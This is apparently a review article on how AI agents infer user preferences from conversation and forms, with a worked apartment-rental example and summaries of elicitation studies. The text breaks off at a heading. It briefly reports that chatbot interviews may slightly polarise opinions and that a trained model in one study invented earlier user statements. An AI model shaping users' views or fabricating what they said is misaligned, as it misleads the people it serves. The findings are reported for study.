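# Inferring what users care about from conversation: methods, accuracy and manipulation

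## What an agent estimates when it infers preferences

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from evidence such as their words, answers to questions and choices. Psychologists, economists and market researchers have practised it for decades, mostly with questionnaires that fix the questions and the permitted answers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made ordinary conversation usable as evidence too. An agent (a program that searches, books or buys on someone's behalf) built on such a model can read a user's description of a problem and estimate which of several competing wishes matters most. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a person to disclose their preferences, whether through a form or a chat.

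Inferring preferences usually produces a handful of numbers. The arithmetic behind them is simple, but Morton (2017) points out in *Multiattribute value elicitation* that using it well takes more conceptual care than it seems to.

### One renter, two apartments

A renter might want low rent, a short commute and plenty of space. Each of these is an objective, something a user wants from an outcome. If no apartment is best on all three, an agent choosing for the renter has to learn how much each objective matters relative to the others. This relative importance is expressed as a number called a weight, and the weights sum to 1.

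Dollars, minutes and square metres can't be added together, so the objectives first need a common scale. For each objective, the simplest method gives the worst apartment on the list a 0 and the best a 1, and places the rest in proportion between them.

| | Worst on the list (0) | Best on the list (1) | Apartment A | Apartment B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | $2,000 | $1,200 | $1,400 (0.75) | $1,800 (0.25) |
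| Commute | 55 min | 15 min | 45 min (0.25) | 25 min (0.75) |
| Size | 30 m² | 80 m² | 55 m² (0.50) | 55 m² (0.50) |

A utility function is a rule that gives each option one score. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum:

u(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3

Here x1, x2 and x3 are an apartment's scores on rent, commute and size, and w1, w2 and w3 are the weights. If the renter's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, apartment A scores 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.55. Apartment B scores 0.45, so the agent should pick A. For a renter with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.60, so the agent should pick B.

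A weight is an exchange rate between scales, not a measure of how much somebody cares about rent in general. With weights of 0.5 for rent and 0.3 for commute, the full $800 range in rent is worth 0.5 and the full 40-minute range in commute is worth 0.3, so one minute of commuting is worth $12 a month. If the most expensive and cheapest apartments drop off the list, leaving rents from $1,400 to $1,800, the renter still feels the same about money and time, and a minute is still worth $12. But the rent range has halved, so rent's weight falls to about 0.33 while the commute's rises to 0.40, which is now the largest weight.

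This is why the UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) tells analysts not to derive weights from importance alone. Its example is a family choosing a car. Safety matters enormously to them, but if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it doesn't help them choose between the cars.

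The weighted sum also assumes that the value of doing well on one objective does not depend on the others. Morton describes a house buyer who would like a park or a swimming pool nearby, but who cares much less about the pool once there is a park. Adding separate points for each would count the same wish (somewhere to exercise) twice, so Morton replaces the two with the one objective behind them. A similar problem arises with a renter who could work from home in an apartment with room for a desk, since extra space makes the commute matter less.

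### Fixed forms and what they lose

A fixed form is a questionnaire whose questions and permitted answers are set in advance. The most familiar kind asks for importance ratings. The renter rates each objective from 0 to 100, and the agent divides each rating by the total to get its weight. People tend to rate everything as important. If the renter answers 90 for rent, 85 for commute and 80 for size, the weights are about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31, and A's lead over B shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01. If the renter had rated the commute 91, B would have won.

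When people rate how much different qualities matter to them, their top ratings can bunch together. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a survey in which 1,396 people rated how much seven qualities of an AI system's answers mattered to them. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 out of 100, factuality 88.7 and fluency 86.8, and 33 people gave all seven qualities the same number. The ratings did show that some qualities mattered less, with an item about values averaging only 54.2, but they gave little information about how people would trade off the top few.

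Morton's more basic complaint is that "how important is X?" has no definite meaning unless we specify how much of X is at stake. For example, it is ill-formed to ask whether money or lives matter more, but not to ask how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives. Decision analysts therefore ask about swings from the worst level of an objective to the best. The renter imagines an apartment that is worst on everything ($2,000, 55 minutes, 30 m²) and says which objective they would improve first. Suppose they pick rent, then judge the commute improvement 60% as valuable as the rent improvement and the size improvement 40% as valuable. Dividing 1, 0.6 and 0.4 by their total gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This is a better question, but the renter has to imagine more to answer it.

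In a pairwise comparison, the renter picks one of two options. This is easy to answer, but it doesn't show how strongly the renter prefers that option. Apartments A and B are the same size and have swapped scores on rent and commute, so choosing A shows only that w1 is larger than w2. Weights of 0.5 and 0.3 fit that choice, and so do 0.41 and 0.39. Some methods ask for the strength in words. In MACBETH, the user rates each difference from "very weak" to "extreme", and the software looks for numerical scores that fit the answers and flags contradictions.

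In conjoint surveys, people choose repeatedly between bundles of attributes, so getting more of one thing means giving up some of another. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had participants make 14 choices, each among three imaginary high schools that differed on seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each person valued each level of each attribute. An attribute's weight was the gap in value between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of these gaps across all seven attributes.

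Forced trade-offs separate objectives that ratings lump together. In *Discrete-choice experiments versus rating scale exercises to evaluate the importance of attributes*, 254 students rated five of six attributes at four or higher, but only four of the six had a statistically significant effect on their choices. The lack of a significant effect does not prove that an attribute is unimportant. The medical review *Conjoint Analysis* lists fatigue among the method's drawbacks and notes that people may act differently when the options are real. Designers also keep the list of attributes short, commonly between three and eight, and a renter whose main worry is street noise cannot express it if noise is not on the list.

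### Stated, revealed and inferred

Suppose the renter writes "the commute is what really matters" and then books viewings at three cheap apartments at the far end of the train line. The sentence is a stated wish, which is what a user says they want when asked directly, on a form or in their own words. The bookings point to a revealed preference, which is what a user's choices or ratings imply they want. An inferred preference is the agent's estimate of what the user wants, drawn from the conversation.

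A careful agent represents that estimate as a set of probabilities. The prior is the probability it gives each candidate set of weights before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. Suppose the agent considers only the two renters above, one who puts rent first and one who puts the commute first, and gives each a prior of one half. A then has an average score of 0.475 and B has 0.525, so an agent that had to act immediately would choose B. It should switch to A only when its posterior for the rent-first weights exceeds two thirds, because B scores 0.20 higher than A for the commute-first renter, while A scores only 0.10 higher than B for the rent-first renter.

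There are reasons to doubt that either the sentence or the bookings accurately show what the user prefers, so an agent that simply matches one of them may be wrong.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic case against stated wishes. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, in fact identical, was the best quality. They favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgments and, when asked for reasons, offer a plausible theory that is sometimes correct. Nisbett and Wilson had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they reported predicting the real influences no better than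 their subjects did.

Later evidence on choosing a home is more favourable to self-report than the stockings study. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent, each described on nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. For choices between films it was 0.57. Other people, who saw all of someone's choices and were paid for guessing the weights accurately, did clearly worse than the choosers themselves, so the choosers were probably not just inferring their weights from their own choices.

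About half of the people in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Only 40% of participants across the studies chose according to the full weighted sum in the formula above. The rest used shortcuts, such as looking only at the attribute they cared about most.

Cash and Oppenheimer found much weaker agreement for schools, with average correlations between 0.34 and 0.54 across four studies. Stated and revealed weights pointed to different schools in 16 to 21% of decisions. The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Morris and colleagues correlated the nine weights within each person, which tests whether people know their own order of priorities. Cash and Oppenheimer correlated each attribute's weights across people, which tests whether those who claim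 to care more about graduation rates than others actually do. People can do well on the first test but poorly on the second. Morris and colleagues also had 100 choices per person, while Cash and Oppenheimer had 14.

Some of the gap is measurement noise, and Cash and Oppenheimer estimated how much by running simulated respondents through the same survey. A simulated user is a program, now usually another language model, that plays a user with assigned preferences. In this study, each was a simpler program that took one real participant's stated weights and always picked the school with the highest weighted sum. Even so, the weights recovered from the programs' choices correlated only 0.79 with the original weights, compared with 0.52 for the people in the study. Simulated users let researchers check estimates against known preferences, but a program that always applies fixed weights has none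 of the human difficulties that make inferring preferences hard.

### Preferences that form during the asking

Revealed preferences have a different weakness, which is that they depend on how they are collected. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of such results. In one study, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino chose between a bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a bet with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the other one. Slovic's explanation is that setting a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws it to the odds.

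A second result is that the attribute people regarded as most important counted for more when they chose between options than when they filled in a number to make the options equally attractive. This held across a range of problems. In one, people chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the costlier programme. A renter who puts rent first may therefore look more rent-driven in a conjoint survey than on a form where they put a dollar value on a shorter commute, and the answers don't show which form is right.

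Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, rather than simply recalling existing ones. Economists resisted this, and some ran experiments with the stated aim of discrediting it, but preference reversals persisted. Two later teams eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Those conditions are mostly absent when someone chooses an apartment, and Slovic lists homes among the important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices to which the finding applies.

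Constructed answers need not be arbitrary. Sometimes a person just doesn't know enough to have a view yet. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy and let them request examples or an explanation before answering. Every participant did so for at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation. The study counted any written preference as success, so it shows that people could answer after getting help, but it is weaker evidence that they would stand by the answer in a shop.

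Inferring preferences matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, because an agent acts on its estimate of what its user wants. If it mistakes the commuter for a saver, it rents apartment A, which is worth 0.40 to them, instead of B, which is worth 0.60. A better search engine would not help, because with more listings the agent would find apartments that were even cheaper and further out.

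When preferences are constructed, an agent's own questions may help create the preference it then tries to satisfy. Slovic reports an argument by the philosopher MacLean about informed consent that also applies to agents. A doctor who explains and frames the options helps build the patient's preference, whether or not the doctor means to. MacLean thought that doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but offered no simple rules for how.

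## Choosing between a conversation and a fixed form

An agent that needs a renter's weights can send a form or start a conversation. The form takes a minute or two and every answer is already a number, but only a conversation lets the renter bring up something not on the list, such as street noise. A conversation also takes more of the renter's time and produces several hundred words that the agent still has to turn into weights.

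Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, wrote this trade-off as a sum that a good method keeps small:

α·C + β·A

C is the effort the user spends supplying the information, for example in minutes or words typed. A is the average gap between the agent's predictions and the user's own answers, and α and β are the weights on effort and error. Effort counts for more when a renter is booking a room for one weekend, but error counts for more before a two-year lease, when extra questions are worth answering as long as the answers reduce A. In several experiments, the extra answers did not reduce A.

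### Five minutes of questions from GPT-4

Li and colleagues call their method generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A language model writes each question after reading the user's earlier answers, and a model then predicts the user's choices from the transcript. GATE combines this adaptive questioning with free wording. Older interactive methods could pick the most useful example for a user to label next, but the user could only label it. Users could write anything in an instruction to a chatbot, but nobody asked them about what they had left out.

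The experiment had 388 participants, each of whom used one method in one domain for up to five minutes. In the three GATE versions, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted, without being asked questions. In the articles domain, which had a large pool of examples, two more groups labelled articles chosen either at random or by an algorithm that picked varied ones.

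The domains were online articles a person would want to read, situations in which it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and strings that look like valid email addresses. Afterwards the participants judged a set of new cases. Using only the transcript or paragraph, GPT-4 estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each case. If it gave 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. Li and colleagues subtracted the score GPT-4 got with no information about the person, and gave credit to methods that raised the score early in the five minutes.

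GATE did best on articles. All three versions clearly beat a baseline with no information about the user, and open questions also did significantly better than either kind of labelling. On the ethics of stealing bread, all three versions again beat that baseline, but none had a statistically significant advantage over the paragraph people wrote unaided.

On the email task, only the made-up examples did significantly better than having no information about the user. GATE still beat the written paragraphs, partly because the paragraphs slightly lowered GPT-4's accuracy. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". In the conference version, which has the same title, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) reported that open questions outperformed the older methods on articles and emails and matched them on moral reasoning.

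GATE's best argument for asking questions may be that people overestimated how well their own paragraphs covered their preferences. For preferences about articles, they rated their coverage at 5.3 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, then lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. For moral reasoning, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Answering GPT-4's questions was also no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

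The conversation was fairly restricted, however. Li and colleagues first let people chat freely with the model, but it repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the latest remark and lost track of the task. Limiting it to one type of question helped. These problems reflected the limits of 2023 models, and later AI interviewers have managed looser conversations.

A more lasting limitation is that none of the six methods was a questionnaire. GATE showed that people sometimes give more useful information when they answer questions about a subject than when they write a paragraph unaided. It did not test whether questions that adapt to the user work better than a good fixed list, which someone choosing between a conversation and a form needs to know.

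### What follow-up questions add, and what they cost

Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, tested follow-up questions in an ordinary web survey. They randomly assigned 1,800 people in the United States to a survey without follow-ups or to one of two chatbots. One chatbot asked people to elaborate or clarify, at most once per question. The other showed people how it had classified their answer and asked whether that was right.

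Across two opinion questions, one about the country's most important problem and the other about the economy, requests to elaborate raised the share of specific answers and the share that included reasons by more than 30 percentage points each. The coders did not know which group each answer came from. Relevance and completeness did not improve, though nearly all the answers were relevant to begin with.

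People also wrote more, but their word choice did not become more distinctive. Word choice is a crude measure, and the result might not matter to a survey researcher, but it does matter for an agent that needs to learn how its user differs from other users.

The surveys with requests to elaborate took six minutes on average instead of three. The first request made people 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to drop out, while later ones had no detectable effect. People who finished these surveys rated them worse for ease, frustration and satisfaction, by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Barari and colleagues ran the survey in July 2024 and used a model from the GPT-3 family, which was already old, so they regard its performance as a lower bound.

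The chatbot that asked for confirmation had a different problem, because people tend to say yes. When it classified people's reasons for judging the economy as they did, 81% accepted its classification, but independent coders agreed with it only 72% of the time. People chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders would have chosen it for 10 to 40% of answers. So if an agent asks a renter "the commute matters most to you, is that right?", a yes is weaker evidence than it seems. Barari and colleagues suggest offering several interpretations to choose from, which might help.

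In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had an AI interview people in Germany about migration policy for about ten minutes, by voice or text. Participants then filled in a standard survey on the same subject and compared the two. Participants found the interview more motivating and engaging, and a large majority said it captured their views much better. But many said they would prefer the standard survey next time.

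People who typed preferred the survey most strongly. Their answers got shorter after about the tenth exchange, which suggests fatigue. People who spoke produced about twice as many words (609 on average, against 300), but only 56% of them reported no difficulty answering, compared with 79% of those who typed. Given a choice, most people picked typing, but the minority who picked voice strongly preferred the interview to the survey.

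These ratings come from a favourable sample. Wuttke and colleagues assigned 1,039 people to the study and analysed 571. They lost about a quarter because they could not match the interview to the survey, which is not evidence of how people felt about the interview. Others, mostly people who had to use voice, gave up during the interview, and they probably include those who disliked it most.

The interviews did contain things that the survey missed. Supporters of two German parties, the FDP and the SPD, averaged fairly similar scores (about 6.5 and 5.2) on an 11-point scale from making immigration easier to restricting it. In conversation, FDP supporters devoted 9% of what they said to social cohesion, and SPD supporters 19%. Similarly, two renters might both rate the importance of their commute at 80 out of 100, one because of childcare and the other because they dislike crowded trains. The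 second might happily accept a long cycle ride.

A conversation may also change the opinions it is supposed to measure. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) describes an experiment in which explaining political views to a chatbot seemed to make those views slightly more polarised.

### Richer answers, equal predictions

None of this shows that an agent with a richer transcript predicts choices better. To test that, researchers have to hide some of the user's choices and compare predictions made from each format. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did so in a preregistered experiment, one whose plan they published in advance. They randomly assigned homeowners to either an AI interviewer that asked its own follow-up questions or a fixed set of questions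 with no follow-ups. Both groups answered aloud about buying windows and doors and about the brand that supplied the test advertisements. A small third group, recruited separately, spoke to professional human interviewers.

| | AI interviewer | Fixed spoken questions | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 139 | 154 | 24 |
| Average words per person | 952 | 609 | 1,404 |
| Cost per interview | $33 | $33 | $163 |
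| Distinct customer needs found | 238 | 188 | 109 |
| Accuracy in predicting ratings | 0.743 | 0.742 | not tested |

A customer need is a benefit that people want, such as lower energy bills. Samples of 24 interviews yielded about 112 needs with the AI interviewer and about 76 with the fixed questions, so group size doesn't explain the difference. Participants spoke their answers in both formats and enjoyed them equally. This fits the idea that Wuttke and colleagues' respondents were tired of typing more than of being questioned, though the topics and countries differ.

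Deng and colleagues built a "digital twin" of each person, a language model that uses one person's data to answer as that person would. Each twin predicted how that person had rated two printed advertisements and two commercials on a scale from 1 to 5. Twins based on conversations missed by an average of 1.03 points (an accuracy of 0.743, where 1 means no error and 0 means the largest possible error), and so did twins based on the fixed questions. The two groups were also equally accurate at predicting how people would rank marketing claims.

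Twins that had only demographic facts, such as age and income, missed by about 1.09 points. Adding what people had said reduced the error by only a few hundredths of a point, and some of that reduction may have come from rating scales on traits such as price consciousness, which the fuller twins also included. For the ratings, the gain over demographics was statistically significant in the fixed-question group and just short of significant in the AI-interview group.

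### An hour of conversation and 25 dilemmas

Thirty minutes about windows may be too little to reveal much about anyone. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The model asked each person ten open questions, one per psychological domain, then three to five follow-ups on unclear or emotionally charged points, and finally wrote a summary. Participants then answered 25 dilemmas in which values or obligations conflict and no answer is correct. Most were multiple-choice, with three or four options. GPT-5 tried to predict the answers from different parts of the interview.

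| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among the other participants | 0.407 |
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 0.392 |
| GPT-5 with the ten main questions and answers | 0.395 |
| GPT-5 with the full interview | 0.400 |
| GPT-5 with the summary only | 0.388 |

The differences could all be due to chance. Guessing that each person would give the most common answer worked as well as using an hour-long interview with that person. Su and colleagues estimate that their data rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points from adding the interview.

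Adaptive questioning did not help either. In the second wave of the study, 26 people also answered four fixed follow-ups, the same for everyone. GPT-5 scored 0.402 with the adaptive follow-ups and 0.394 with the fixed ones, but with so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from 3 points in favour of the fixed follow-ups to 4 points in favour of the adaptive ones. The comparison is a little uneven because people gave shorter answers to the fixed follow-ups and answered them after the dilemmas.

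A result like this could mean that GPT-5 misread good evidence or that it had no good evidence to read. To find out which, Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit all 453 wrong predictions that GPT-5 made from the full interview on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas. For each one, the auditor looked for a passage that should have made at least one option more or less likely. It found none in 85% of cases. In 4% GPT-5 had overlooked the passage, in another 4% it had failed to combine several passages, and in 7% it had drawn the wrong conclusion from the right passage.

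If these labels are right, even a reader that corrected every error for which the auditor found evidence would have raised accuracy on these dilemmas only from 42% to about 51%.

The auditor had the answers, though, and hindsight can affect what looks like evidence. It found evidence for 63% of the 60 correct predictions it examined. Su and colleagues therefore ran a second audit in which the auditor saw only the transcripts and the questions, for every combination of person and dilemma. It found relevant evidence in 52% of the 782 combinations, but only nine included an explicit statement by the person about the kind of situation in the dilemma. Where there was evidence, the option it favoured was the person's choice 35% of the time, while predicting the most common answer would have been right 48% of the time.

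The blind audit is the more convincing of the two because it doesn't depend on deciding after the fact what should have counted. Both relied on language models, and no person checked the labels. A second model from a different company gave similar results, labeling about 90% of the errors as lacking distinguishing evidence.

The transcripts did contain some information about personality, which GPT-5 also used to make two guesses at each person's Myers-Briggs type, a popular classification of personality into 16 types. One of the guesses was right for 33% of people when the transcripts included only the main questions, and for 54% when they also included the adaptive follow-ups. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits but not the rules by which they decide. The claim about traits has weaker support than the claim about decisions. Predictions of the Big Five,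 the personality scores that psychologists use more widely, hardly improved with the follow-ups (from 0.604 to 0.617), and the Myers-Briggs result depends on self-reports from 46 people.

Interviews can sometimes predict people's answers. Deng and colleagues describe earlier research in which two-hour AI interviews with more than 1,000 Americans predicted their answers to surveys and behavioural experiments better than demographics did. They point out that those interviews covered many of the same subjects as the tests, such as political views and family background. Su and colleagues' interviewer never asked about the situations in the dilemmas, whereas an agent helping someone rent an apartment would at least ask about apartments.

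### Why a rich answer can leave a choice open

A long answer helps an agent choose only if people who want different things would have answered differently. The agent in the earlier example starts out thinking the renter is equally likely to be rent-first or commute-first, and should switch from apartment B to A only if the probability of rent-first passes two thirds. To pass that threshold, it needs an answer that a rent-first renter is more than twice as likely to give as a commute-first renter.

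Suppose the renter talks for five minutes about cooking most evenings, being close to family and wanting a simpler life. The agent learns a lot about the renter and could probably guess their personality type fairly well. But either kind of renter could just as easily say this, so the probability stays at one half and the agent still picks B.

After five minutes of conversation that hasn't changed the agent's choice, the renter mentions having once moved 15 minutes further out to save $300 a month, or $20 for each extra minute of commuting. A minute is worth $12 a month under the rent-first weights and $60 under the commute-first weights, so only a rent-first renter should have taken that deal. People don't always follow their weights, so suppose that a rent-first renter is six times as likely as a commute-first renter to have taken it. The probability that the renter is rent-first then rises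 to 6/7, or about 0.86, and the agent should switch to A.

Deng and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They gave each twin in the AI-interview group its owner's response to the other advertisement of the same kind. The average error fell from 1.03 points to 0.85, several times the improvement from all the other information the twins had beyond demographics. Part of this gain probably came from showing how generously the owner rates things. When the twins ranked marketing claims, where generosity makes no difference, the extra example brought only a small and statistically insignificant gain.

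Asking about situations closer to the decision does not always improve predictions. Su and colleagues' fixed follow-up questions covered forced compromises and rules that people had broken, which seem similar to the dilemmas. GPT-5 cited the answers in 59% of its predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas, but they did not make it more accurate. Someone can describe a painful compromise at work without revealing whether they would report a friend to the police.

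People also make some choices without reasoning about them. Deng and colleagues found that the twins gave more analytical reasons for their ratings than their owners did, especially for images and videos, where people mostly reported quick reactions. They suggest that an interview collects considered accounts of past decisions, which may be poor evidence about a two-second reaction. Even when a twin had its owner's explanation of a response to the same advertisement, it missed the ratings by 0.74 points on average. A renter's immediate dislike of an apartment may be just as hard to predict from a conversation.

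The topic of the questions seems to matter more than whether they adapted to people's answers, which would help reconcile the results. GATE's questions were about the decisions that the model later had to predict, and they worked better than having no information. Deng and colleagues asked about the product, which helped a little. Su and colleagues asked about life in general, which didn't help. This reading is plausible, but none of the three studies tested it, and they differ in many other ways.

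### Which format to use

A fixed form works better when the objectives are few and already known, and the agent mainly needs to learn how much each one matters to the user. A conversation about rent and commuting can go on for a long time without showing how much more rent the user would pay for a shorter commute. A form can get at this directly by having the user compare the value of going from the worst rent to the best with that of going from the worst commute to the best. Forms also make it easy to compare answers between people, or from the same person a year apart, because everyone gets the same questions. They suit people who are in a hurry or typing on a phone.

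The accuracy a form would lose is harder to estimate. People answered Deng and colleagues' fixed questions and Su and colleagues' fixed follow-ups in their own words. Neither study compared a conversation with importance ratings or other tick-box answers, so their results are better evidence for dropping adaptive follow-ups than for dropping open-ended answers.

A conversation is a better choice than a fixed form when nobody knows yet what the form should list. The evidence for this is fairly strong, since the AI interviewer in Deng and colleagues' study found 50 more needs than fixed questions did for a similar budget. A conversation is also useful when a user's words could mean several things. "Somewhere convenient" might refer to the commute, the shops or a landlord who is easy to reach, and one follow-up question can settle which.

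For a decision as expensive as a lease, it makes sense to have a conversation first and then use a fixed form. As Wuttke and colleagues note, the answer options in a survey can suggest considerations people did not already have in mind, so a renter who sees the form first may just repeat its options.

Suppose the renter's form covers rent, commute and size and yields weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Apartment A then wins by 0.55 to 0.45. In conversation, the renter mentions sleeping badly in a previous apartment on a main road. The agent adds noise to the list and asks how much it would be worth to go from the noisiest apartment to the quietest. The renter says half as much as going from the highest rent to the lowest. Keeping the other ratios the same, the four weights for rent, commute, size and noise are 0.40, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.20. If A faces a busy street and scores 0.2 for quiet while B scores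 0.8, the totals are:

- A: 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.24 × 0.25 + 0.16 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.48
- B: 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.24 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.52

B is now the better apartment. The agent could not have found the missing objective from the form alone, and it would have had to guess how much weight to give a remark about bad sleep without the question about swings.

*Dynamic Surveys* (Lei, Ladenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in this order for groups. Each person answers one open question, then a follow-up that GPT-4o writes in response. Meanwhile, the model sorts the answers into themes, which people then rate and rank. One student complained that some engineering courses were outdated and, after a follow-up, named the courses on AI and language processing and said what to add. The 93 students in the two trials gave mostly encouraging feedback, but Lei and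 colleagues did not test whether the ratings predicted anyone's choices.

The conversation can be short. In Wuttke and colleagues' study, typed answers started getting shorter after about ten exchanges, so questions that could change the decision should come before then. An agent's developers also need to recheck the length whenever they change the underlying model. When Wuttke and colleagues tried their instructions on the newer GPT-5, it asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o.

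## Deciding what to ask and when to stop

An agent can ask only a few questions before the renter tires of answering, so it needs a way to compare questions before asking them and to tell when another question is no longer worth the renter's time.

### Expected information gain

Statisticians faced the same problem when choosing which experiment to run, and their solution starts with entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the agent gives probability p to the renter being rent-first and 1 − p to commute-first, the entropy is

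H(p) = −p·log2(p) − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 bit when the two kinds of renter are equally likely and 0 when one kind is certain. Because the answer to a question isn't known in advance, the agent calculates the entropy after each possible answer and averages the results, weighting each by how likely that answer is. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking minus this average.

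Suppose the agent asks whether the renter would accept 15 more minutes of commuting to save $300 a month. It initially thinks the renter is equally likely to put rent or commute first, and it expects 90% of rent-first renters and 20% of commute-first renters to say yes.

- The chance of a yes is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.
- After a yes, the probability of rent-first is 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82, and the entropy is 0.68 bits.
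- After a no, the probability is 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.11, and the entropy is 0.50 bits.
- The average entropy afterwards is 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.60 bits, so the expected gain is 0.40 bits.

Now suppose the agent asks whether the renter cooks most evenings, and expects 60% of rent-first renters and 50% of commute-first renters to say yes. The chance of a yes is again 0.55, but the probability that the renter is rent-first moves only to 0.55 after a yes or 0.44 after a no. The expected gain is 0.007 bits, less than a fiftieth of the gain from the trade-off question.

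These figures are accurate only if the percentages behind them are. If commute-first renters would actually say yes to the trade-off half the time, the agent will overestimate the question's value and draw too strong a conclusion from the answer.

### Splitting the work between two models

Language models are good at phrasing questions and listing what people might care about, but less reliable at tracking probabilities over a conversation. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system, OPEN, that therefore splits the work between GPT-4 and a statistical model. GPT-4 listed ten features of news articles that a reader might care about, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by likely importance. The statistical model then held a sample of possible sets of weights for these features, with more variation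 in the weights of features that GPT-4 had ranked higher.

For each question, the statistical model calculated the expected information gain of every comparison between two options with two features each, and picked the comparison with the highest. GPT-4 turned that comparison into an ordinary question, with a made-up article to illustrate each option. After the reader chose, the statistical model raised the probability of the weights that had predicted the choice.

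About 40 people tried each version of the system for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. Handa and colleagues measured how much and how early prediction accuracy rose. Given the same answers, the statistical model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. Its questions also led to better predictions than comparisons GPT-4 made up by itself. People did significantly worse when they had to interpret the bare list of features without GPT-4's phrasing.

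OPEN's statistical model could only accept a choice between two options, so the system could not use open questions. Those had done best on articles in GATE, and when GPT-4 made the predictions, they were far more useful than comparisons. The full OPEN system still performed best, and it also predicted choices better than people's own rankings of the ten features did. The study covered only one subject and used a model that is now old.

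OPEN had no information about which preferences tend to go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that learns this from the complete preference profiles of earlier users. CAPE estimates how a person wants an AI's answers written. If a new user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE raises its estimate of how likely they are to want formal definitions, and may ask about that next. It can also predict preferences it never asked about.

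Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on simulated users with medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems. Each user cared about an average of two to four criteria out of 20 to 30, and volunteered no information. After five questions, GPT-4.1 wrote a response to fit the estimated profile and also judged the fit. Scores in the table are scaled from 0 for a generic response to 100 for one written with the user's full profile.

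| | Medical | Maths | Social | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to ask informative questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by trial and reward | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| No questions, average preferences of earlier users | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

CAPE beat the trained language model by a wide margin, but that model has only 8 billion parameters and did worse than asking no questions on three of the four subjects. Asking no questions is a more useful baseline. It relies on what earlier users wanted on average, which already gave 72 to 82% of the possible improvement. CAPE's five questions added four to six points.

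Choosing questions adaptively accounted for little of that, since five adaptive questions worked about as well as six random ones. But without the learned links between preferences, the score stayed close to the population average no matter how many questions the system asked. An apartment service with records of earlier renters should probably work on those links before its choice of questions.

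The study also shows how simulated users can mislead. When Bose and colleagues used simulated users who elaborated on their answers, the trained language model invented earlier statements by the user, and the simulator responded as if they were real, whereas a real renter would probably object.

### Where the first estimate comes from

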